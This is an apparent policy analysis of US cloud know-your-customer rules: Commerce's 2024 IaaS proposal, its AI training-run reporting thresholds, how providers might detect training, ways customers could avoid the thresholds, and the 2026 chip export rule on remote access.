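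BSA objected that a supplier can't see inside a reseller's business and so can't judge its good faith. This seems fair, since a supplier can read a reseller's written program but can't easily tell whether anyone follows it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried that resellers, who guard their customer lists, might have to share them with companies that could take those customers away. The text doesn't seem to require resellers to share the names of ordinary customers, but it does require them to share the names of anyone who trains a reportable AI model.

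Keeping the names with the reseller creates a problem for investigators. The proposal would have required the reseller to keep good records, but they would have been in Norway, and the section on resellers does not require it to give them to American police. An investigator would still need help from the Norwegian authorities, or from a reseller that cooperated to keep its supplier.

### The exemption for providers that look for abuse

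A provider could avoid most of this by applying for an exemption. To qualify, it would need a system for detecting and responding to "red flags" that suggest hacking, which Commerce called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. A red flag might be strange activity on an account, a complaint from a victim, or a suspicious identity document. The provider could respond by watching the account, contacting the customer, closing the account or calling the police. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the program.

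Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) stressed that having a program to deter abuse wouldn't guarantee an exemption. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and would consider how far the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it joined a consortium for sharing data about threats. An exempt provider would no longer have to run a customer identification program or certify it each year, but it would have to send Commerce yearly updates on its abuse-deterrence program.

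The industry much preferred abuse-deterrence programs to identity checks. The *IaaS Multi Association Letter*, from eleven associations, asked Commerce to emphasise these programs because hackers are unlikely to give their real names but must at some point behave in ways typical of hacking. It cited NSTAC, the presidential advisory committee, which had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and had recommended abuse-deterrence programs instead. The letter added that many of the associations' members already analysed customers' behaviour for signs of abuse.

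CCIA objected to the exemption procedure because Commerce had set no deadline for its decisions and could revoke an exemption at any time, with no notice, appeal or grace period. It predicted that many companies would therefore spend their money on identity checks that don't work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the exemption was partly self-defeating, because a provider has to collect identity documents to spot suspicious ones. That objection is weaker, since Commerce listed suspicious documents only as an example of a red flag and asked providers to look for relevant red flags.

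If his provider had received the exemption, the programmer in Ohio might never have had to prove that he was American, but the provider would have monitored his account for signs of hacking just as it monitored the account in Oslo. Identity checks apply to foreigners, at least on paper, while the abuse program covers a provider's accounts in general, and the signs of hacking are much the same whatever the customer's nationality.

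The exemption didn't cover AI training reports, so an exempt provider would still have to report a foreign customer who trained a large enough model. To do that, it would need to know which of its customers were foreign, but it could limit that check to customers renting very large amounts of computing, who are few and usually have a sales representative.

### Cutting off a person or a country

Identification and record-keeping wouldn't stop a verified customer from hacking, so Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts, which it called "special measures". It first had to find that a foreign person had a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks or reselling them to people who did, or, to act against a whole country, that a significant number of people there were doing the same.

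If Commerce did this to Norway, which is hard to imagine, the programmer in Oslo could lose her server without having done anything wrong. An American citizen living next door could keep his, but he couldn't lawfully open an account for her if the measure banned that.

The Secretary would first have to investigate, consult other departments, and weigh the harm to American cloud companies and to legitimate business. The Secretary would then have to put the decision in writing, in unclassified form.

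These measures would also have been slow. Under the rule text, providers wouldn't have to act until 180 days after the decision, and the decision would lapse after 365 days, so a measure would bind them for only 185 days unless Commerce extended it. In the preamble, however, Commerce wrote that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. A measure that takes six months to bind is no use against a hacker who changes servers every day. It would matter much more to a reseller, which has offices, contracts and customers and can't disappear overnight.

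BSA accepted that a special measure might occasionally be necessary, but wanted Commerce to try diplomacy first and to consider whether a ban would just move customers to foreign clouds, where hacking is harder for American officials to detect.

### What it would cost

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect 25 to 1,837 firms and cost a total of $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The highest cost estimate is more than 600 times the lowest, so the range isn't much help in deciding whether the rule was worth having.

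The estimated number of firms varies so much because Commerce didn't know how many resellers there were. Its low figure counts 25 core providers and no resellers. Its high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce admitted that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this was the wrong category, and pointed to a census heading for hosting and data processing that contains over 17,000 businesses. Many of those presumably don't rent out servers either, but it's a more natural place to look for firms that do.

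The estimate for checking new accounts is even less reliable. It runs from $77,880 to about $71.5 million. At 20 minutes per check, that corresponds to a range from 20 firms checking 100 accounts each to 1,837 firms checking 1,000 each. The low case implies only 2,000 new accounts a year across the American cloud industry. Commerce believed that four large providers dominate this market, and it's very hard to believe that together they sign up so few foreign customers.

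Commerce's estimate includes 20 minutes for each new foreign customer, but it also seems to leave out the time spent establishing that other customers are American. Commerce counted new accounts "subject to the proposed rule", and an account isn't subject to the rule once the provider has established that the customer is American. If most of a provider's customers are American, checking them could easily be the larger expense. This item also excludes existing customers, some of whom would need checking too.

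The Internet Infrastructure Coalition gave much higher figures. It cited a survey in which each customer review cost banks $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days, but those reviews must involve far more work than checking someone who wants to rent a small server. More relevantly, one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and over $1 million to set up a program. The member is anonymous and had an incentive to estimate high. But even at a fifth of that cost, set-up for 25 firms would total $5 million, or $500,000 a year over ten years, which is more than Commerce's low estimate of the total annual cost.

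Commerce also made a smaller mistake in estimating the government's own costs. It put the cost of reviewing the paperwork at $409,200, based on 500 filings, two staff, ten hours each and $102.30 an hour, but those numbers multiply to $1,023,000.

Commerce gave no figure for the rule's benefits, writing that it lacked the data to put a precise monetary value on them and that the potential costs of attacks were "undoubtedly high". Attacks surely are costly, but the benefits depend on how many attacks the rule would prevent and how many investigations the records would speed up, and Commerce didn't estimate either number.

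### Which duties touch US customers

The last column assumes a customer who is a US person, has only American owners and rents for its own use.

| Duty | Foreign customer | US customer |
|---|---|---|
| Giving details at sign-up | Yes, at least the listed minimum | Yes, enough to show US status; the full minimum according to the preamble |
| Identity check | Yes | Due diligence on the claim to be a US person; a full check on the strictest reading |
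| Refusal, restriction or closure if the check fails | Yes | Possible, if the provider can't establish US status |
| Records kept for two years | Yes | Not required, though the provider may keep proof of its diligence |
| Periodic re-checks | Yes | No, unless the account gains a foreign owner or the customer resells to a foreigner |
| Annual certification to Commerce | Yes, including figures on unverified accounts | Only as part of the total number of customers |
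| AI training report | Yes, by name | No |
| Monitoring under an abuse-deterrence program | Yes, if the provider seeks the exemption | Yes, if the provider seeks the exemption |
| Special measures | Yes | No |

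## Which AI training runs would trigger a report

A provider would normally have kept a foreign customer's details in its own files. It would have had to name the customer to Commerce if the customer used the provider's machines to train a large model with, in Commerce's words, "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce put off deciding which models fit that description, so the scope of the reporting duty remained unsettled.

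### A definition with two tests in it

The first test in Commerce's definition is about what the model can do. The model must have the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model, or other "technical parameters of concern", and it must be capable of helping with some part of a cyber attack. Commerce gave seven examples:

- social engineering, such as tricking people into giving up their passwords
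- finding vulnerabilities in software
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website until it stops working
- data poisoning, which corrupts the data that a system relies on
- choosing targets and deciding which to attack first
- generating or spreading disinformation
- controlling hacked computers remotely

This list excludes very few modern language models, because any model that writes fluent English can write a phishing email. Including disinformation is also odd. Elsewhere in the proposal, Commerce defined malicious cyber activity as attempts to compromise computer systems, networks or the information on them, and posting a false news story from an ordinary account doesn't meet that definition.

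The dual-use foundation model is a narrower category, which Commerce took from the 2023 order. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Safeguards don't exempt a model, so a model whose safeguards stop it from writing malware still counts if it could write malware without them.

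A cloud provider would struggle to apply any of this because it would often have to file its report before the training run had finished, when even the developer doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do.

The second test avoids the problem. A model counts if it meets technical conditions that Commerce would publish in the Federal Register and update as the technology changed. Commerce suggested that these might include the amount of computing used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. A provider could then check a number without having to judge whether the model could help with phishing. Commerce also called these conditions a "binding interpretation" of the definition, which suggests that a model that didn't meet them wouldn't count, even if it was good at hacking.

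Commerce appears never to have published the conditions. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code notes that CustomsMobile reproduces. The temporary test in Biden's order is therefore the only one with specific numbers.

### The interim threshold

In the Federal Register text of the order, Biden set two conditions for use until Commerce chose its own. A model had to meet both:

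- Its training required more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, typically adding or multiplying two numbers.
- Its training took place on a cluster with machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

The first condition measures the total work, and the second measures how fast the cluster could do it. A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to do 10^26 operations at full speed. Real clusters run well below their top speed, so they would take longer.

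Biden's parallel test for American developers applied the threshold of 10^26 operations without a cluster condition, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. He left the lower threshold out of the test for foreign customers, presumably because a DNA model is not much use for hacking. A foreign laboratory could therefore have rented American computers to train a biology model with 10^24 operations, and the interim test would not have required the provider to report it.

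### A run on 25,000 chips

Suppose a company in Seoul rents 25,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training. The following estimate assumes that each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. It also assumes that the company gets 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and that all the chips work for the whole run.

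10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69.4 million ÷ 25,000 = about 2,780 hours, or 116 days

If a chip-hour costs $2, the bill comes to about $139 million.

The Seoul company passes 10^26 operations after about four months, but the interim test doesn't cover its model. Its cluster has a peak speed of 25,000 × 10^15, or 2.5 × 10^19, operations per second, which is a quarter of what the second condition requires. To meet that condition, the company would need 100,000 H100s, which would finish the same job in 29 days. A customer willing to wait four months could therefore train the same model on a quarter of the chips and stay outside the test.

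Biden's order didn't specify the numerical precision at which to measure a cluster's speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so measuring at that precision would bring the requirement down to 50,000 chips. It's also unclear where a cluster ends. If the company's 25,000 chips sit in a building with 75,000 others on the same fast network, the cluster could be the company's share or the whole building. The order counts machines that are "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of links joins them, which arguably includes the whole building. If so, the same training run would be reportable in a large data centre but not in a small one.

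*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues on using cloud providers to help regulate AI, estimates that meeting the 10^26-operation requirement would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. This looks too high, because at a peak of 10^15 operations per second those chips would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and around 38,000 of them would be enough. The estimate may be based on a slower version of the chip. Even 60,000 H100s would fall short of the cluster condition at 16-bit precision if the cluster includes only the chips the customer rents.

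The threshold was a fixed number, so all of these chip counts fall as chips get faster. A run that needed 100,000 chips of one generation would need far fewer of the next.

### When a provider has to report

Suppose the Seoul company rents 100,000 chips instead, so its run clearly meets both conditions. Under section 7.308 of Commerce's proposal, the provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. A transaction is any transfer of value, including a proposed one. If the company signs the contract on March 1 and the provider knows what the chips are for, the report is due by March 16, quite possibly before the training starts.

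The duty can also arise later, if a modest project grows until it meets the technical conditions.

Commerce probably didn't intend "could result" to be read literally. A literal reading might require a provider to report a foreign company that rents 100,000 chips to run a finished chatbot, because the company could use them to train a large model instead. In Commerce's example about an investment paid partly in computing credits, the provider has reason to believe that the foreign company intends to train a covered model, and doesn't just know that it has enough chips.

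Commerce took its definition of knowledge from the export regulations. A provider has knowledge of something if it is sure of it, substantially certain that it will happen, or aware of a "high probability" of it. Commerce would infer that awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

The Seoul company might tell its provider that the 100,000 chips are for "research computing" after its chief executive has said in a newspaper interview that it is building a giant language model. If the account manager has read the interview, the provider can't rely on the company's description. If the provider's managers have told sales staff never to ask big foreign customers about their plans, that looks like wilful avoidance. But a provider that asks, gets a plausible lie, and sees nothing that contradicts it probably doesn't have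 knowledge.

To report a training run, a provider needs to know both that the customer is training a covered model and that a foreign person is behind it. A provider might know that the model is covered and still fail to report the run because it believes the customer is American.

In the preamble, Commerce described the standard a bit differently, writing that a provider would break the rule by not reporting a transaction that it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could cover a provider that was only careless, whereas the formal definition requires some kind of awareness. The formal definition would presumably take precedence, but a provider facing large fines might not want to rely on that.

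The report would identify the customer's ultimate beneficial owner and the location from which the training request came, and give the payment and technical details. The provider would have to certify that the report was true, and fix any mistake within 15 days of learning of it. Commerce could ask follow-up questions about any activity or risk that concerned national security, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

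The deadlines for foreign resellers and their American suppliers can conflict. A reseller's 15 days to report can run from when it learns of a covered transaction, but its supplier's 30 days always run from the transaction itself. If, 40 days after the transaction, the reseller learns what its customer is training, the supplier's deadline passed ten days earlier.

Reporting a training run would not have stopped it. Special measures depended on past abuse, and *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that no explicit authority required a provider to halt a foreign customer's training because someone might misuse the model later.

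### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' code and data, and they build their systems to prevent it. But they can still learn something about a customer's work from how much computing it uses.

The provider can start with its billing records, which show which chips a customer has rented and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify these. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours and the peak speed gives the most computing the customer could have done. A customer with 1,000 H100s can do at most about 3.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, so the provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations on its machines that year without examining anything else. By the same calculation, it can ignore every customer with fewer than about 3,200 H100s, which will be nearly all of them.

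The ceiling doesn't show what the few remaining customers are doing. The Seoul company could be training one enormous model, training fifty small ones, or answering questions from millions of chatbot users. Heim and colleagues describe several signs that would help distinguish these uses. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate. They exchange data with each other in regular patterns to keep their copies of the model in step, and send comparatively little to the outside internet. In fifty small runs, the chips would form fifty separate groups, with most data exchanged within each group. A chatbot would send more data to the outside internet because it has to communicate with its users.

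Between October 2023 and February 2024, the researchers interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that providers often already collect this kind of information to keep their services running well. They concluded that providers could probably recognise large pre-training runs and estimate their size. They also cited an earlier program for classifying computing jobs, which distinguished between ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

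If a provider ran such a program on 10,000 jobs and it misclassified 5 percent of them, 500 would be wrong. Heim and colleagues warned that this error rate could be too high for reports to a regulator. Counting chips first and classifying only the biggest customers helps a great deal. A provider can also ask those customers what they're doing and compare their answers with the readings.

Researchers have since got better at telling training from other work:

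- Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy from routine readings that chips produce about once a second, such as power, utilisation and memory use, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that their program hadn't seen before.
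- Kimpson and colleagues tried to do it from the power supply of a whole data centre. Training alternates between a phase of heavy calculation and a phase in which the chips exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the 2024 proposal. The second comes from one chip and the third from simulated data, and a job that isn't training can set off the power detector if its pattern of power use is similar. Disguising a training run makes it harder to detect, but usually also makes it slower or less efficient.

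The power methods are also designed for an inspector who doesn't trust the company operating the data centre, but under Commerce's proposal the operator itself would do the reporting, and it could read its own meters. Power readings might still be useful to a provider that rents out whole machines, because the customer then controls the software and might interfere with the chips' own readings.

None of these methods shows whether a model will be good at hacking. To learn that, the provider would have to see the code or training data, or test the finished model. It can see how much computing a customer uses and roughly what type of work it is, so in practice it could apply a compute threshold but not Commerce's list of seven capabilities.

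### Splitting a run

A customer could split one training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues compare this to structuring, in which a money launderer breaks up a large payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the Seoul company does half the work with one American provider and half with another. The model still exceeds 10^26 because Biden's first condition counts all the operations a model requires, not just those on one account. But each provider sees only 7.5 × 10^25, so neither would know of a reportable run unless the customer mentioned it or the providers shared information. Commerce didn't propose requiring them to share it.

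The customer could also train the model halfway with one provider and then move it to the other. The researchers therefore recommended that providers look at the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. A company using 100,000 chips is running a very large workload even if it leaves after two weeks.

One argument for a high threshold is that it would discourage developers from splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need about ten providers to stay under it, and few companies can supply computing on that scale. The argument is good for a model that needs 10^27 operations, but not for one that needs 1.5 × 10^26, which could be split between two providers with each staying under the threshold.

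The cluster condition creates a simpler gap because it applies to each data centre separately. If the Seoul company rents 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres belonging to the same provider, neither site reaches 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The interim test then doesn't require a report, even if the provider knows everything about the run.

Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips needed to exchange huge amounts of data after every step. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose groups of chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting a training run across sites has become significantly more feasible, but that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. Providers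 might detect a split run from the volume of data and the internet addresses involved, but that would be difficult unless they shared information.

Developers can't yet train the very largest models in secret by spreading the work across distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a finding that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, which is below the "tens of billions" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. It's unclear whether such methods can keep up with the biggest developers. If they do, governments could lose the ability within a decade to physically detect the largest runs, according to the paper.

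### Fine-tuning a model that already exists

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A hacker can therefore fine-tune a large model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, instead of training one from scratch.

Fine-tuning takes very little computing by comparison. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/170,000 of the threshold. This would take around 420 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed above, or less than seven hours on 64 of them, and the provider would have no reason to notice it.

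Fine-tuning legally counts as training, because Commerce defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It's less clear whether a fine-tuned model would count as a large one. Under Biden's interim test, one could argue that a fine-tuned model "requires" the computing used to train the original model plus the computing used to fine-tune it. But a fine-tuning job on 64 chips won't meet the cluster condition unless the cluster includes every other machine on the same network.

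Commerce suggested measuring a model by the computing used in pre-training. Under that measure, if the original developer had used more than the threshold, every foreign customer who fine-tuned the model might be training a covered model, even on a handful of chips. The provider would have to report the customers it knew about, but it would rarely know, since it can't see which weights they have loaded. Whether a customer was reported might therefore depend on whether they had mentioned the model's name to technical support.

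### Buying a model's answers

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies.

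Even if Commerce had finished the 2024 proposal and enforced it perfectly, it would not have covered a company buying answers from an American model. The buyer sends text to a program that someone else chose and gets text back. It isn't renting a computer on which it can run its own software, so the service isn't IaaS. The seller would have no duty under the proposal to verify or report the buyer, however many answers it bought. If the model ran on a rented cloud, the cloud company's customer would be the American developer.

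The Chinese company would then have to train its own model. If it used its own chips in China, no American provider would be involved. If it rented American computers, the provider would apply the threshold to the new model's training, and probably wouldn't count the computing an American developer had used to build the model that produced the answers.

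## Customer checks moved into chip export licences

Commerce appears to have neither finalised the 2024 proposal nor formally withdrawn it. AGORA listed it as "not yet enacted", based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since then. Commerce has instead built customer checks into its export rules for AI chips. The checks are for companies from China and other embargoed countries, not for foreigners in general, and a business that finds such a customer may need a licence to serve it.

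### What is left of the 2024 proposal

The proposal rested on two executive orders, one of which is still in force. Trump revoked the other, Biden's 2023 order, which had instructed Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models and to make foreign resellers verify their own customers. IEEPA gives its powers to the president, who delegates them by executive order, so Commerce would probably need a new order or a different statute to impose either duty.

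Trump's 2021 order is still the legal basis for the identity checks, the record-keeping, the exemption for providers that look for abuse, and the power to ban accounts. The order depends on the national emergency over hacking declared in 2015, which lapses unless the president renews it every year. Trump has extended it to April 1, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

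Commerce could therefore still issue a final rule on identity checks. Like the programmer in Oslo, a foreign company renting 100,000 chips would have to prove who it was, but its provider wouldn't have to tell Commerce about the training run. A foreign reseller would also have to identify itself as a foreign customer, though it might not have to check the people it resells to. But almost six years after Trump's order, a final rule doesn't look like a priority.

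The draft AI rule withdrawn in March 2026 was separate from the know-your-customer rules for cloud computing. It would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### Renting what you can't buy

Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The seller of a controlled item may need a licence, which is the Commerce Department's permission for a particular transaction. Since October 2022, Commerce has used these controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

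For years the controls didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips. In January 2009, Commerce issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud isn't subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, when a customer in Shanghai runs a program on a server in Singapore, there is no export to license because nothing has been shipped to China.

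In November 2023, Commerce introduced what this section calls the headquarters test. Wherever the chips are going, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation is a Chinese-headquartered cloud company operating outside China.

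A Beijing company therefore can't avoid the licence by having its Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. But if an independent Singaporean company bought them and rented them to the Beijing company, the 2023 test didn't apply, because the company receiving the chips was Singaporean.

### From a red flag to a condition of sale

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a new control on exporting the weights of some advanced models. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the rule was also meant to restrict China's access to computing in offshore data centres.

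Commerce included a "red flag" for cloud providers. In export control, a red flag is a fact that should make a business suspicious enough to ask more questions before going ahead. Commerce worried that a foreign-owned customer could train an advanced model on rented American machines and then send the weights abroad without a licence. The provider would have to consider who owned its customer even though it wasn't shipping any chips.

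In some cases, Commerce also began to treat renting out chips like shipping them. For certain licence-free sales to the United States and eighteen allied places, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips anywhere else, including by giving cloud access to them, according to an alert on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. If a shipment's chips totalled more than 253 million TPP (total processing performance, the export regulations' measure of computing power), equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, Commerce had to receive the promise before the first export.

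The rules were more lenient on inference, which means running finished models. A data centre operator with advance approval to receive chips could rent them out for this purpose. Commerce would forbid this only if it put "equivalent restrictions" on computing in the United States, according to an August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Commerce rarely ties limits on foreign data centres to its treatment of American ones.

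The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for exporters. In May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, but it didn't remove the rule from the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The law firm Pillsbury noted at the time that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

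Alongside the May 2025 announcement, Commerce issued guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies. Kharon, which sells compliance research, summarises it as a warning that providing American chips or cloud services for such training may require a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That covers a provider whose Chinese customer mentions a contract with a military intelligence agency, but an ordinary Chinese internet company could keep renting cloud computing to train a chatbot.

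In January 2026, customer checks became a condition of selling some chips to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some sales that Commerce had previously expected to refuse, on conditions that included KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. Relying on KYC here is strange, because the procedures have to work inside Chinese data centres, where American officials can't easily check whether anybody follows them.

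The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips to a different part of the regulations, as part of the worldwide licensing system. When Commerce stopped enforcing that system, exporters asked whether the test still applied. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, Commerce answered that the test still applied to "all destinations outside the United States". Honest data centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

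The May guidance still concerned who receives the chips, so an independent operator in Singapore could keep renting them to a company in Beijing.

### Section 744.24

Commerce addressed renting directly in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), here called the 2026 remote-access rule, took effect on November 19. It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. (It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, because a Trump order changed the official term.)

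An exporter selling 2,000 H100s to a Finnish company with a data centre near Helsinki needs a licence if it knows that the company will rent most of them to a company headquartered in Beijing. Commerce will review applications case by case. "Knowledge" is defined as in the 2024 proposal, so awareness of a high probability can be enough.

If the Finnish company buys the chips for local customers and signs up the Beijing company a year later, the exporter has done nothing wrong. But the Finnish company now needs a licence itself, even though the chips haven't moved. The export regulations cover "in-country transfers" as well as exports, and a transfer includes a change in what an item is used for within the same foreign country. Commerce treats the new rental as such a change, which lets it regulate the cloud service through the chips without declaring that cloud access is an export. Wiley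 concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it.

Putting the chips into a Taiwanese server wouldn't avoid the export regulations. Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exception doesn't apply here.

Commerce expects chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A chip seller has to ask a data centre operator about the operator's own customers, and the operator has to keep checking new ones. These checks don't start with a written identification program, as they would have under the 2024 proposal. The operator does them because it might otherwise need a licence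 it doesn't have.

Commerce made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat to national security. That may be right, but operators will have trouble applying the exception. Training a big recommender system also takes many chips, and an operator can tell little from power or network readings about what the trained model is for. The operator will often have to rely on what the customer says.

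The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen that happen before.

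Commerce also skipped the usual public consultation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to act without prior notice. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The restrictions depend on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, so a data centre in Norway can need a licence. Johnson instead describes them as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

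Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing to these customers have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. That isn't long, because applying by then isn't enough, and the comment period ends only four weeks earlier. The consequence of missing the deadline is also vague. An operator may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it could lose access to new chips, but it's less clear what would happen to the chips already in its data centre. Morrison Foerster adds that some of Commerce's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable.

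A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual customer is. Commerce considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as Commerce receives the required reports, which are monthly according to Stan. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

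### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Section 744.24 applies only above 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

That cluster is small by current standards. The following estimate shows how long it would take to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's interim test, again assuming the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

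12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second at peak

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second in practice

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

Even at full speed, a cluster at the licence threshold would take more than four years to reach the threshold for a training report. A Chinese customer can therefore need a licence for a cluster too small to have triggered a report.

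A company staying just under the new threshold couldn't compete with the largest developers, but it could still do a lot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its December 2024 model, on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A cluster of 760 chips could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. The same cluster could finish the fine-tuning job described earlier, on a model of 100 billion parameters, in about half an hour.

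As chips improve, it also takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach 12 million.

TPP measures speed, not the total work done. On the threshold alone, a Chinese customer who uses 800 H100s for an hour is over the limit and one who uses 700 for a year is under it, even though the second does more than 7,000 times as much computing. Commerce may have chosen speed because it is easy to check. An operator can count the chips assigned to a customer before the work begins, but to apply a limit on total operations it would have to guess how long the customer will stay.

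Splitting the chips between buildings won't necessarily get a customer under the limit, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Two halls with 500 H100s each would count together if the operator runs them that way. The 2023 interim test had no such provision.

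If the sites belong to unrelated operators and are not linked, each would seem to get its own allowance. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, or 7,000 in total. It would struggle to train one very large model across them, for the reasons given earlier, but it could easily train ten smaller ones or run a chatbot.

It's also a bit unclear whether to count each customer's computing separately or add it all together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to supplying "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in another to supplying "companies" there. If an operator rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers, no customer is near the limit, but the total is above it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, and expects the threshold and how to add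 up computing to be key subjects for comments.

### ByteDance in Norway and Tencent in Southeast Asia

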